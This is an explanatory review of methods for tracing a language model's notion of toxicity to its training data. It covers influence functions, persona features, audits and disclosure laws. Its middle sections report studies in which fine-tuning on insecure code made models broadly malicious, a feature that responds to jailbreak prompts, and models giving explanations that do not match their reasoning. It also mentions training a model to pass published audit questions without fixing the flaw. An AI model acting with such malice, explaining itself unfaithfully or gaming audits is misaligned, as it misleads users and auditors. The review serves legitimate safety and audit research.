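None of these methods has come close to covering the whole training corpus of a large model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all of it by looking for exact matches between a model's output and its training text instead of estimating influence. The tool works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public, and covers 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from both pretraining and post-training. Scoring that much text at the fastest speed Coalson and colleagues report would take a single processor about four years, even with a tiny model in place of the real one.

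OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a chatbot's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches made of the least common words, about 23 stretches for a 450-token answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many relevant words they share with the whole conversation. This takes only about 4.5 seconds because the tool stores the training data in an alphabetical index.

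Liu and colleagues say that the documents OLMoTrace retrieves shouldn't be interpreted as having caused the answer. A model could have learned an insult from thousands of pages that word it slightly differently, none of which would match. The search is also bad at finding the source of ideas. If a chatbot writes a polite paragraph claiming, in original wording, that an ethnic group is subhuman, OLMoTrace may return only documents that share a harmless phrase with it.

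The tool is even less suited to tracing judgements. A chatbot's verdict on a comment may be the single word "toxic", which appears in a huge number of documents, including ones about chemicals. A longer explanation gives the tool more text to match, but it would find documents that share the explanation's wording, and the explanation may not describe the criterion the model applied.

*DataDignity* (2026), which also ranks possible source documents for an answer, similarly warns that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, not definitive proof that it caused the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, with so many methods available, people could choose whichever one supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company could pick a method to blame a forum for its chatbot's insults or to clear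 its own post-training data. The safest response is to name the method before looking at the results and to confirm the most important results by retraining.

### From writing to judging

Even perfect influence scores for a model's insults would only show which text makes the model likely to write them. If models learn what counts as toxic mostly from text showing how people react, tracing insults would mostly miss that text, especially given the word-order effect that Grosse and colleagues found.

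The influence function doesn't have to trace output, however. The quantity *f* can be anything that changes smoothly with the weights, including a toxicity score read from the model's activations. To trace a verdict on a comment *x*, researchers could ask the model whether the comment is toxic, as Schick and colleagues did, and use

$$f_{\text{verdict}}(x) = \ln p(\text{Yes} \mid x) - \ln p(\text{No} \mid x)$$

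Text with a positive influence on this quantity makes the model more likely to call the comment toxic. Suppose the quantity's gradient in the two-weight example is (2, 0). Text A then has an influence of 2 on the quantity and text B has none, although B had more influence on the toxic completion. A developer who traced the completion and deleted B would not change how the model classifies the comment.

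Contrast pairs would make the trace more specific. If a harassment report is scored with and without a quoted slur, the difference between the two verdict scores measures how much the slur itself affects the verdict. Researchers can trace that difference in the same way. High-scoring pages would be those that trained the model to react to the word even when a victim is quoting it. The influence of pages that only made the model more likely to flag harassment reports in general would mostly cancel out.

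This would avoid the circularity in IF-Guide because the model would supply the verdicts, and no classifier would need to decide which comments are toxic. None of the experiments by Coalson, Isonuma, Jiao and their colleagues traces a verdict of this kind. The method would still have the usual weaknesses of influence functions, so researchers would need to retrain a small model without the top-ranked pages and ask it about the same pair. For a chatbot, they would also need influence scores that cover both pretraining and post-training, which Grosse and colleagues leave to future work.

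## Tracing an internal toxicity concept back to training text

Researchers could trace either a model's verdict or its internal response to a comment back to training text. The internal response is how far the comment's activations lie along a toxicity direction. Tracing it means asking which text made the direction respond to insults, rather than which text made an insult likely. These questions can have different answers, because a model can represent a comment as toxic without this affecting the next word, and because preference training changes a model's writing much more than its internal distinction between toxic and acceptable text.

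Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, adapted the influence function to the second question. They wanted to avoid top results that share an output's words but not its meaning, a common problem when tracing a single output. They cite earlier work in which simple word matching did at least as well as influence-based methods at finding the text behind a factual answer.

### From an output to a direction

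Write *a*(*x*) for the activations at one layer when the model reads a comment *x*, and *v* for the direction that represents the concept. The concept's strength in the comment is then *v* · *a*(*x*), and Concept Influence traces this strength instead of the probability of an output:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

(The paper leaves out the minus sign, but without it a high score would mean that the training text *z* weakens the concept.)

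The chain rule splits the formula into steps that are easier to follow. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the training text with respect to that text's activations. Let *J* be the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each activation changes when each weight changes. Then

$$I_v(z) = -\,v^{\top} J(x)\, H^{-1} J(z)^{\top} g$$

This is easiest to read from right to left. Training pushes the activations on the training text opposite to *g*, because that lowers the loss. *J*(*z*) turns this push on activations into a push on weights, and the inverse Hessian accounts for resistance from the rest of the training data. *J*(*x*) turns the resulting change in weights into a change in the comment's activations. Finally, *v* picks out the part of that change along the toxicity direction.

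If the comment is a harassment report that quotes a slur, a page scores highly when giving it slightly more weight in training would make the direction respond more strongly to the report. The page needn't contain any abuse. For example, a forum rule that lists the slur among banned words could score highly.

But a page that pushes every text along the direction also gets a high score, even if it doesn't move toxic and acceptable comments further apart. As with verdicts, it would therefore be better to trace the difference between the two comments in a contrast pair. The researcher still has to choose *v*, and a direction learned from Jigsaw labels would lead back to the origins of the Jigsaw raters' notion of toxicity.

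### Two shortcuts

Concept Influence takes about as much compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues use a series of simplifications to derive two methods from it that need much less compute.

The first simplification is to drop the Hessian, which other researchers have tried with mixed results. That leaves the product of the two Jacobians, which describes how training on one text changes the activations on another. The second simplification is to drop this product too, leaving only −*v* · *g*. This assumes that a shift in the training text's activations produces the same shift in the comment's activations.

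Next, they replace −*g* with something that is easier to compute. For a training example with a prompt and a reply, they take the activations on the training reply and subtract the activations on the reply that the model would have written itself. This gives the *Projection Difference*:

$$I_{\text{PD}} = v \cdot \big[a(\text{training reply}) - a(\text{model's own reply})\big]$$

The idea is that training moves the model from its own reply towards the one in the data. The last simplification is to leave out the model's own reply, so that it doesn't have to write one. The resulting method, the *Vector Filter*, only measures how strongly the training reply activates the direction:

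$$I_{\text{VF}} = v \cdot a(\text{training reply})$$

Kowal and colleagues call these methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That description is generous, because the product of the Jacobians is not guaranteed to be close to the identity matrix, and the step from a gradient to a difference between replies is intuitive, not derived. But the chain does show what each shortcut ignores.

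The earlier model with two activations, one for listed words and one for attacks on a person, shows why the model's own reply matters. Its toxicity direction was (0.8, 0.6). Here are three training replies:

| Training reply | Activations | Model's own reply | Vector Filter | Projection Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sympathetic reply that quotes a slur | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | 4.6 | 0 |
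| Polite claim that a group is subhuman | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The Vector Filter ranks the sympathetic reply above the hateful claim. The Projection Difference ranks them correctly because the model would have quoted the slur anyway, so it has nothing to learn from the example. But if the model's own reply hadn't contained the slur, the sympathetic reply would have scored 3.2 and again ranked above the hateful claim. The Projection Difference corrects for what the model already does, but not for a direction that overweights listed words.

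The savings in time are large. These are the times for 1,000 training examples, not counting the work of inverting the Hessian, which only the last two methods need:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At these speeds, scoring 8 million web pages, roughly the size of GPT-2's corpus, would take about 108 days with Concept Influence and about 5 days with the Vector Filter. These are rough estimates that assume the same hardware and pages as long as the examples. The Projection Difference is harder to apply to pretraining because a web page has no prompt and reply. Researchers could let the model continue the first half of a page and compare its continuation with the actual second half.

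### Tracing "evil" in fine-tuning data

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, starts to behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. As directions, they used *persona vectors* from an earlier paper, *Persona Vectors* (2025). Each vector represents a character trait and seems to control how strongly a model shows it. They studied two traits, "evil" and sycophancy.

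The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. Each method ranked the training examples. The researchers then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, trained again, and had a language model rate the new model's answers for the trait from 0 to 100.

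Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the trait score substantially, and training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. Qwen scored about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples. The paper reports that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and both traits, though its abstract claims only "comparable performance".

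The Vector Filter and Projection Difference worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour under study, as extreme opinions resemble "evil" answers. The Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data. This makes sense because wrong sums don't resemble evil answers, even though training on them can make a model's answers more malicious. An example's activation therefore doesn't always indicate its effect in training.

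The paper also compares the methods on a violent answer about revenge that mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing. The researchers grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder feature. The ordinary influence function matched the answer's details, ranking groups such as "legal terms" and "tax relief" highest, while Concept Influence matched the concept and ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. The paper reports that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but this ratio means little because the two methods measure different quantities.

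The model that rated the final answers also helped choose what to trace, since the researchers used the answers it had rated most evil. Detoxify has a similar double role in IF-Guide. The overlap is less of a problem here because the bad examples in the datasets were already labeled, so the researchers could check how many each method found.

A second test used OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that volunteers wrote to train chatbots. About 2–3% of the messages are toxic. Kowal and colleagues ranked the English conversations by their estimated contribution to the "evil" trait and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the safest ones:

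| Training data | "Evil" score (0–100) | Score on a conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, chosen by the Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The result is useful in practice because the method that needs the least compute kept the whole gain in capability and avoided most of the increase in "evil" answers. But all three "evil" scores are very low, and scores generally rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data. For very small selections, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though the difference was within the margin of error.

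"Evil," like harmfulness, is a different concept from toxicity. Researchers could apply the same mathematics to a toxicity direction, but success with one concept doesn't guarantee success with another.

### A direction that already exists

In all of these experiments, the model had its "evil" direction before it was trained on the data under study, so the experiments identify text that strengthens an existing direction. To find the origin of a toxicity concept, researchers would need to identify the text that created the direction in pretraining, which is harder because the direction could change with the corpus.

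Concept Influence keeps *v* fixed. Imagine that slightly different training data moved the average toxic comment in the two-activation model from (5, 4) to (4, 5). Its score along the old direction would fall from 6.4 to 6.2, so the method would treat the new data as weakening the concept. But if acceptable comments stayed at (1, 1), the new difference of means would be (3, 4), which gives a direction of (0.6, 0.8). The average toxic comment still scores 6.4 along that direction, so the concept is as clear as before and only its direction has changed.

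Reusing the old model's toxicity direction in a new model causes little error if the training data changes only slightly. The error could become large when researchers remove a whole class of text and train from scratch, so they should look for the direction again in the new model.

### Text that builds part of a model

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied how parts of a model first form in pretraining. They worked mainly on *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely.

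The influence scores use only the head's own weights. They trace how much the head promotes the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. Using only these weights takes less compute and makes the scores more specific, but it misses training text that helps the head indirectly by changing earlier parts of the model.

The researchers trained four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, and focused on the part of training when the heads emerge. In the smallest model, this part covered about a million training samples, and they selected the 100,000 most influential. In one set of experiments they ignored these samples during training, and in another they repeated them.

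Ignoring the samples slowed the heads' development, while repeating them sped it up. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had no comparable effect. The influential samples also had a larger effect than other samples with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences, so the scores reflected more than simple repetition. This is a stronger test of origins than Kowal and colleagues' because the researchers changed the pretraining data and watched a component form.

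Much of the text that mattered was computer code, LaTeX, database entries and long strings of meaningless characters, which few people would have guessed. By analogy, the text that helps a toxicity direction form might not look toxic, so a researcher who inspected only abusive pages could miss it.

The patterns also carried over between models. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the samples that were influential for the smallest model, then generated new text from those descriptions. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16%. Text based on the largest model's own influential samples raised that model's score by less than 3%. If toxicity behaved similarly, researchers could use a small model to search for its sources.

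The heads still formed in models trained without the most influential samples, and these models eventually reached about the same induction scores as the others. The heads also kept developing when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in part of the training run. Chen and colleagues conclude that the influential samples mostly affect how quickly the heads form, and that the heads themselves are a "collective property" of the training text as a whole.

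That conclusion may be too broad. Removing the top tenth of samples left at least half of the total influence in place. The researchers also removed text from only a limited period of training, and similar text is spread evenly through the corpus. A model trained from start to finish on text with almost no repetition might never form induction heads.

The evidence for sparse autoencoder features, which are closer to a toxicity concept, is much weaker. Chen and colleagues show a few top-ranked samples for two features in the 70-million-weight Pythia model. One feature responds to mathematical notation, which its top samples contain, and the other responds to line breaks, which are frequent in its top samples. Chen and colleagues didn't remove these samples and retrain the model, so the examples only show that the rankings look sensible.

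### If toxicity forms the same way

If a model's toxicity concept also develops from the training text as a whole, removing the pages with the highest influence scores would mostly delay it, and no list of documents could count as its source. Researchers could more usefully ask which kinds of text matter and in what proportion.

Some earlier results are consistent with this. After Welbl and colleagues removed 78% of the documents from their corpus, a toxicity classifier built on the model's representations still worked almost as well as before. In the 4chan experiment, accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text, as one would expect if many posts each contribute a little.

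Induction heads are an imperfect analogy for a toxicity concept. They help a model with almost all text, because almost all text repeats itself, while a toxicity concept helps only with the small share that contains abuse or reactions to it. Because less text supports it, a toxicity concept could depend much more on particular pages.

An induction head has a single task, but two models can both have a clear toxicity direction and still score a friendly insult in African American English differently. Perhaps ordinary text is enough to give a model the direction, while a small amount of text in the dialect determines how the direction responds to "I saw his ass yesterday". In that case, the general concept would come from the whole corpus, and the response to that sentence from a few thousand pages. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could do so by measuring the influence of training text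 separately on clear insults and on borderline comments.

### The text that activates a "toxic persona"

A simpler way to look for an internal concept's origin is to find the documents that activate it most. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They could examine this closed model because they work at OpenAI.

In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code until it became broadly malicious. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most on 44 test prompts, then steered the model with each one to see which changed its behaviour. Ten had especially strong effects, and the researchers named the strongest the "toxic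 persona" feature.

The documents that activated the feature most strongly were mostly "toxic speech by morally questionable characters". The feature also responded to jailbreak prompts that tell a chatbot to play an uncensored character. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and suppressing it in the malicious versions made their answers less malicious.

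Wang and colleagues measured whether answers showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, which differs from the usual sense of "toxic" as rude or hateful. A calm suggestion to rob a bank would count, but swearing wouldn't. The feature may well overlap with toxicity in the usual sense, since abusive speech activates it, but the study doesn't measure how much.

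The steering results show that the feature affects what the model writes, but not which text created it. Wang and colleagues say only that models plausibly learn such personas in pretraining. The documents they inspected came from open collections of web text and chatbot conversations, not from the data they used to train the autoencoder.

A document can activate a feature strongly without having had anything to do with its origin. A novel that appears next year may activate the "toxic persona" feature more than any page in the training data, although GPT-4o obviously didn't learn from it. Being in the training data isn't enough either, because a text changes the weights only as far as the model fails to predict it. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score is

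$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = p - 1$$

where *p* is the probability that the model already gives to the token. At *p* = 0.1 the size of the gradient is 0.9, and at *p* = 0.99 it is 0.01, or 90 times smaller. A familiar insult can therefore activate the feature strongly while teaching the model almost nothing new. (It may have taught the model a lot earlier in training, which a score computed on the finished model would also miss.)

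The reverse error is just as likely. If models learn what counts as toxic from people's reactions, then a calm reply such as "that was uncalled for" could help form the concept without activating it much. In Kowal and colleagues' mathematics data, for example, wrong sums strengthened a trait without resembling it.

### A million web pages ranked by activation

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) come closest to searching for the pretraining sources of such a feature. They studied four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and found features similar to those in GPT-4o. Amplifying one of these features made Gemma 3 27B give malicious answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

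They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly the pages activated each of 23 features on average. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination and control, sarcastic opinion pieces, and first-person accounts of abuse. So at least some of these features respond to a victim's story as well as to an abuser's speech. The same confusion could lead a toxicity probe to flag a harassment report.

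After inspecting the pages, Vetter and colleagues trained models on them. Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 pages that most activated a feature made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written pages didn't reliably make the models malicious, even after a language model had turned them into prompts and replies. The highest rate of malicious answers was 4.6%, and a third of the answers at that setting were incoherent.

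The outcome changed when GPT-4o mini used the pages only as inspiration for new prompts and replies. Gemma 3 then gave malicious answers up to 10.4% of the time and stayed mostly coherent. With random pages as inspiration, the rate at the same setting was 4.0%. Both the content of the pages and the form in which the model saw it therefore mattered. The researchers suggest that the new examples may connect a persona learned in pretraining to the chatbot's role, rather than teach a new persona.

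This is evidence about which text can strengthen a feature later, but it doesn't establish where the feature came from. The four models' developers haven't published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues used pages from an open corpus as a substitute. They describe their attribution as correlational. A direct test would add or remove such pages during pretraining, but they didn't have enough computing power to run one.

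### Building the concepts in

Another approach is to decide in advance which concepts a model will use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Guide Labs' model Steerling-8B, which passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. Software tagged more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to predict the tags along with the text. Each concept adds a separate amount to the score of every possible next token, so a user can see exactly how much it contributed.

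Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling attributes its outputs to training data, and they describe this, for the user, as retrieving similar training data. Similar text has the same limits as text that activates a feature. It shows what the model associates with an output, but a similar page may not have affected the model, and a page that did may look quite different.

The labels could be more useful than the retrieval for tracing a concept. If one of the concepts were abusive language, researchers could list every passage with that tag, change some of the tags and train again. They would know where much of the concept came from because the developers had supplied it through the tags. The concept would then reflect how the tagging software classifies text, including African American English and quoted slurs. The model might also have a different notion of toxicity, since some of its predictions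 don't go through the labelled concepts.

This openness seems to reduce the model's ability only a little. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But the method has to be part of training from the start, so it can't explain the toxicity concept of a model trained without it.

### The missing experiment

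None of these studies traces a toxicity direction to pretraining text and then checks the result by training without that text. Researchers have carried out most of the separate steps, often for a different concept or at a different stage of training:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Find a toxicity direction that affects a model's writing | Shown in several models, mostly with directions from Jigsaw labels |
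| Show that the direction matches the model's own verdicts | Not shown for toxicity, though a similar test worked for harmful requests |
| Change the pretraining corpus and see the internal distinction change | Shown for 4chan posts as a group, with small effects on probes |
| Rank training examples by their influence on a direction | Shown for "evil" and sycophancy in fine-tuning data |
| Rank pretraining samples by their influence on a component, then remove them | Shown for induction heads and similar heads in small models |
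| Find the web pages that most activate a related feature | Shown for malicious personas, with a substitute corpus |
| Rank pretraining text by its influence on a toxicity direction, then train without it | Not shown |

The last step looks feasible on a small scale. Chen and colleagues' tracing took 80 hours of processor time for a model with a billion weights and 384 hours for one with 7 billion, though only for single attention heads. Retraining the model takes the most computation, but the 4chan experiment included a dozen such runs with a billion-weight model.

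Researchers could start from a similar model with a public corpus and derive the toxicity direction from the model's own judgments of what is toxic. They could then use Concept Influence to rank the pages by their effect on a contrast pair, such as a harassment report with and without a quoted slur. Next, they would train three new models: one without the top-ranked pages, one without the same number of random pages, and one without the pages that activate the direction most. They could then find the toxicity direction again in each model and compare how strongly the two versions of the report activate it.

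If only the first model stopped reacting to the quoted slur, the influence scores would have identified text that the reaction depends on. If all three still reacted, the reaction might come from the corpus as a whole, or the scores might be wrong. Removing larger shares of the ranked text could help distinguish these explanations, because a reaction with many weak sources should fade gradually as more of them are removed.

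## Why closed models are hard to inspect and what would justify trust

Researchers need a model's corpus and training code to retrain it without certain pages, and its weights to see how removing them changed a toxicity direction. Developers of closed models publish none of these. If a chatbot calls a harassment report toxic because the report quotes a slur, an outsider can usually only send it more text and read the replies.

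### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as word probabilities. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. *Outside-the-box* access provides information about how developers built the system, including data, code and documentation.

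For an implicit notion of toxicity, it helps to divide access a little differently. (A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from some point during training.)

| Access | What a researcher can do | Question about the notion |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Collect verdicts, including on contrast pairs | Which texts does the model call toxic? |
| Probabilities | Compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | How close is a text to the line, and which edits move it? |
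| Weights | Probe, steer and fine-tune | Which internal distinctions affect the verdict? |
| Training data | Search and count texts, labels and ratings | What could the model have learned its notion from? |
| Training code with checkpoints | Watch the notion develop, and retrain on changed data | Which text made a difference? |

Researchers can get the weights of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but not the training data. The last row also requires the training data and a lot of computing power. Checkpoints are useful even without retraining, because a researcher can give the same comments to the checkpoints from just before and just after post-training and see which verdicts changed.

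Probabilities show effects that text output hides. Suppose a model calls the harassment report toxic with probability 0.95, and with probability 0.55 once someone replaces the slur with "a slur". If the service always returns the most likely answer, the verdict is "toxic" both times and the slur seems not to matter. If the service picks answers at random according to their probabilities, the researcher can ask repeatedly. The typical error of an estimate from *n* answers is

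$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.55 and 100 answers, the standard error is about 0.05, small enough to detect a gap of 0.40. But measuring a gap to within about 0.01 takes around 5,000 answers per version when both probabilities are near one half, whereas two queries would be enough with direct access to the probabilities.

### When the classifier changes without notice

Repeated queries only help if the system stays the same between them. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent Perspective the same RealToxicityPrompts sentences that Gehman and colleagues had sent it by September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The rescoring removed almost half of the dataset's toxic prompts, and the top quarter of the scale contained 5,228 sentences instead of 25,000.

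Pozzobon and colleagues then looked at HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models and was only about six months old. HELM had scored each model's outputs once, when it added the model. They rescored all the outputs in April 2023. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of toxic outputs, 13 models got new values, which changed the ranks of 24 models. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved from 35th place to 23rd (the least toxic model is first). The values for the most recently added models didn't change. So the old ranking partly reflected when HELM had added each model.

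The changes also affected research on detoxification. A method called UDDIA had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when it was rescored months after a conference accepted the paper. The paper had taken its comparison figures from older work. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA compared less favorably with the others than it had in the paper.

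Rescoring only a model's outputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers also use Perspective to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. If they keep the old labels, the "toxic" prompts include many that the new version of Perspective scores as non-toxic, and these provoke less toxic text. Models then look safer on toxic prompts than they would if the same version had scored both prompts and outputs.

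Jigsaw may well have improved Perspective by retraining it, since part of the aim was to reduce bias, but the lack of notice damaged the comparisons. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such large differences, and Perspective's maintainers had said that they couldn't notify users of every update. The researchers could detect the change only because the sentences had stayed the same and the old scores were public. A company that updates a chatbot can also change the chatbot's notion of toxicity without notice, and outsiders who didn't save its earlier judgments would have nothing to compare the new ones with.

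### Limits of black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only inputs and outputs would miss important problems even in a system that never changed. One difficulty is that a chatbot is often several systems. One filter may screen the user's message before the language model writes a reply, and another may screen the reply. If the chatbot refuses to help an employee edit a harassment report that quotes a slur, the language model may have treated the report as toxic, or a small classifier may have blocked the slur before the model read it. An auditor with black-box access can't tell which happened, and tracing the error through the language model's training data would be pointless if the classifier caused it.

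Developers who know the test questions, as they would with a published list of contrast pairs, can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw. A model can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. For instance, a moderation model could flag African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English equally often overall if, in AAE, it wrongly flagged friendly insults and missed an equal number of real attacks.

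White-box access would allow a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to a user's politics. Testers can collect conversations in which it doesn't pander, but these are weak evidence of how it will behave in the next one. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that it treats both alike. For toxicity, an auditor could test whether a classifier can identify the author's dialect from the model's activations. The result would probably be harder to interpret, because dialects differ in their words and a model has to represent the words. Failing to find a signal also wouldn't prove that there isn't one.

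Most of their evidence concerns attacks that make models misbehave, where gradient-based methods have a clear record of finding failures. They admit that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Those methods have an even weaker record on toxicity, since a probe trained on Jigsaw comments may recover the Jigsaw raters' criterion instead of the model's. With access to the weights, researchers can ask better questions about a model's notion of toxicity, but they haven't yet settled which criterion any model uses.

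*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system. Auditors can repeat queries easily, the method works for any kind of model, and the results reflect how the system behaves in use. This last advantage matters because a wrong verdict on a harassment report harms the employee, while a distinction found by a probe may never affect a verdict. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

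### Whether a model's explanations match its reasons

A closed chatbot can also explain its verdicts. Accurate explanations would make audits much easier, but Casper and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' justifications tended not to match their actual reasoning.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures the mismatch by identifying the concepts in a question, finding which ones most affect the model's answer, and comparing these with the concepts mentioned in its explanation. Suppose a model gives the harassment report a toxicity score of 0.90. Replacing the slur lowers the score to 0.30, while removing the colleague's name lowers it only to 0.88. (These numbers are invented.) If the model explains that the report "targets a named colleague", the explanation is plausible but wrong, because the score depends far more on the slur than on the name.

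The researchers tested three models on two question-answering datasets and concluded that explanations can be plausible yet unfaithful, which can make users overconfident. They didn't test toxicity verdicts, so it remains unknown how often explanations of those are unfaithful. The basic comparison needs only text inputs and outputs, so an outsider could run it on a closed chatbot. But, like a contrast pair, it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

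Tests of this kind are also hard to apply to toxicity. One common test gives the model its own explanation and checks whether it reaches the same verdict. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) points out that the result is difficult to interpret, because a comment can be toxic for several valid reasons and a free-form explanation can relate to the comment in complicated ways. The paper also discusses the argument that existing tests measure only *self-consistency*, meaning agreement among the model's own outputs. A model that flags comments because they contain slurs, but always gives "disrespect for the reader" as the reason, would be self-consistent even though its explanation is wrong.

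An explanation is therefore most useful as a hypothesis. If the chatbot says it flagged the report for attacking someone, a tester can remove the attack, keep the quoted slur and ask again.

### What the European Union requires

Outsiders can't reliably learn the criterion from outputs or explanations, but developers could disclose how they formed it. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission adopted a template for these summaries on 24 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Template for the public summary of training content*.

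In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI hadn't yet published any of the required summaries. They graded five summaries from other developers. Four passed, including the one for Apertus, an open Swiss model, which got top marks throughout, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They argue that if small open-source teams could write an adequate summary, rich companies could too.

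On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the office gained this power, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

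The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the companies that received requests hadn't published a summary or taken part in informal talks with the office. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

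OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much such a document can reveal about toxicity. The model's training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI names one dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the rest by kind, for example "community and general-interest sites". OpenAI states several times that it filtered the data for quality and safety, but does not give the cutoff it used to exclude text.

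In Longpre and colleagues' experiments with C4, which comes from Common Crawl, the loosest toxicity filter didn't change how much toxic text the model wrote, while the strictest halved it. Developers using either filter could truthfully write "Common Crawl, filtered for safety", so readers can't tell from that description how much the filtering reduced toxic output.

OpenAI gives slightly more detail about illegal content, which it may remove with keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers. This hardly helps readers learn how OpenAI treats rude language, since most of it is legal.

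OpenAI also used its earlier models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, to write some of the training data, and it lists safety as one purpose of the synthetic data from other, more specialised models. Part of Astra's notion of toxicity may therefore come from those models. To trace it, an outsider would have to investigate each of them as well.

The template's purpose explains some of these gaps. Mondaq describes the summaries as a way for copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to find out whether a developer used their content. They can learn that from a list of sources, but someone whose harmless post would be deleted by a filter needs to know the filter's rule.

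### What California requires

California's law on training data, AB 2013, comes closer to requiring developers to disclose a criterion. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists 12 topics that developers must cover in a public, "high-level" summary. Two could matter for toxicity. Developers must describe the types of labels in their datasets and state whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose.

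A developer could describe its labels and data cleaning in one sentence, such as "We used labels for toxicity and removed toxic pages to make the model safer." Readers would learn the type of label and the purpose of the cleaning, but not whether raters saw the author's dialect or whether "I saw his ass yesterday" counted as toxic.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions "human trainers" as a source of data but includes nothing about labels. On cleaning, OpenAI writes only that it reduces personal information and uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. Anthropic has also posted a disclosure, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to base theirs on these early examples.

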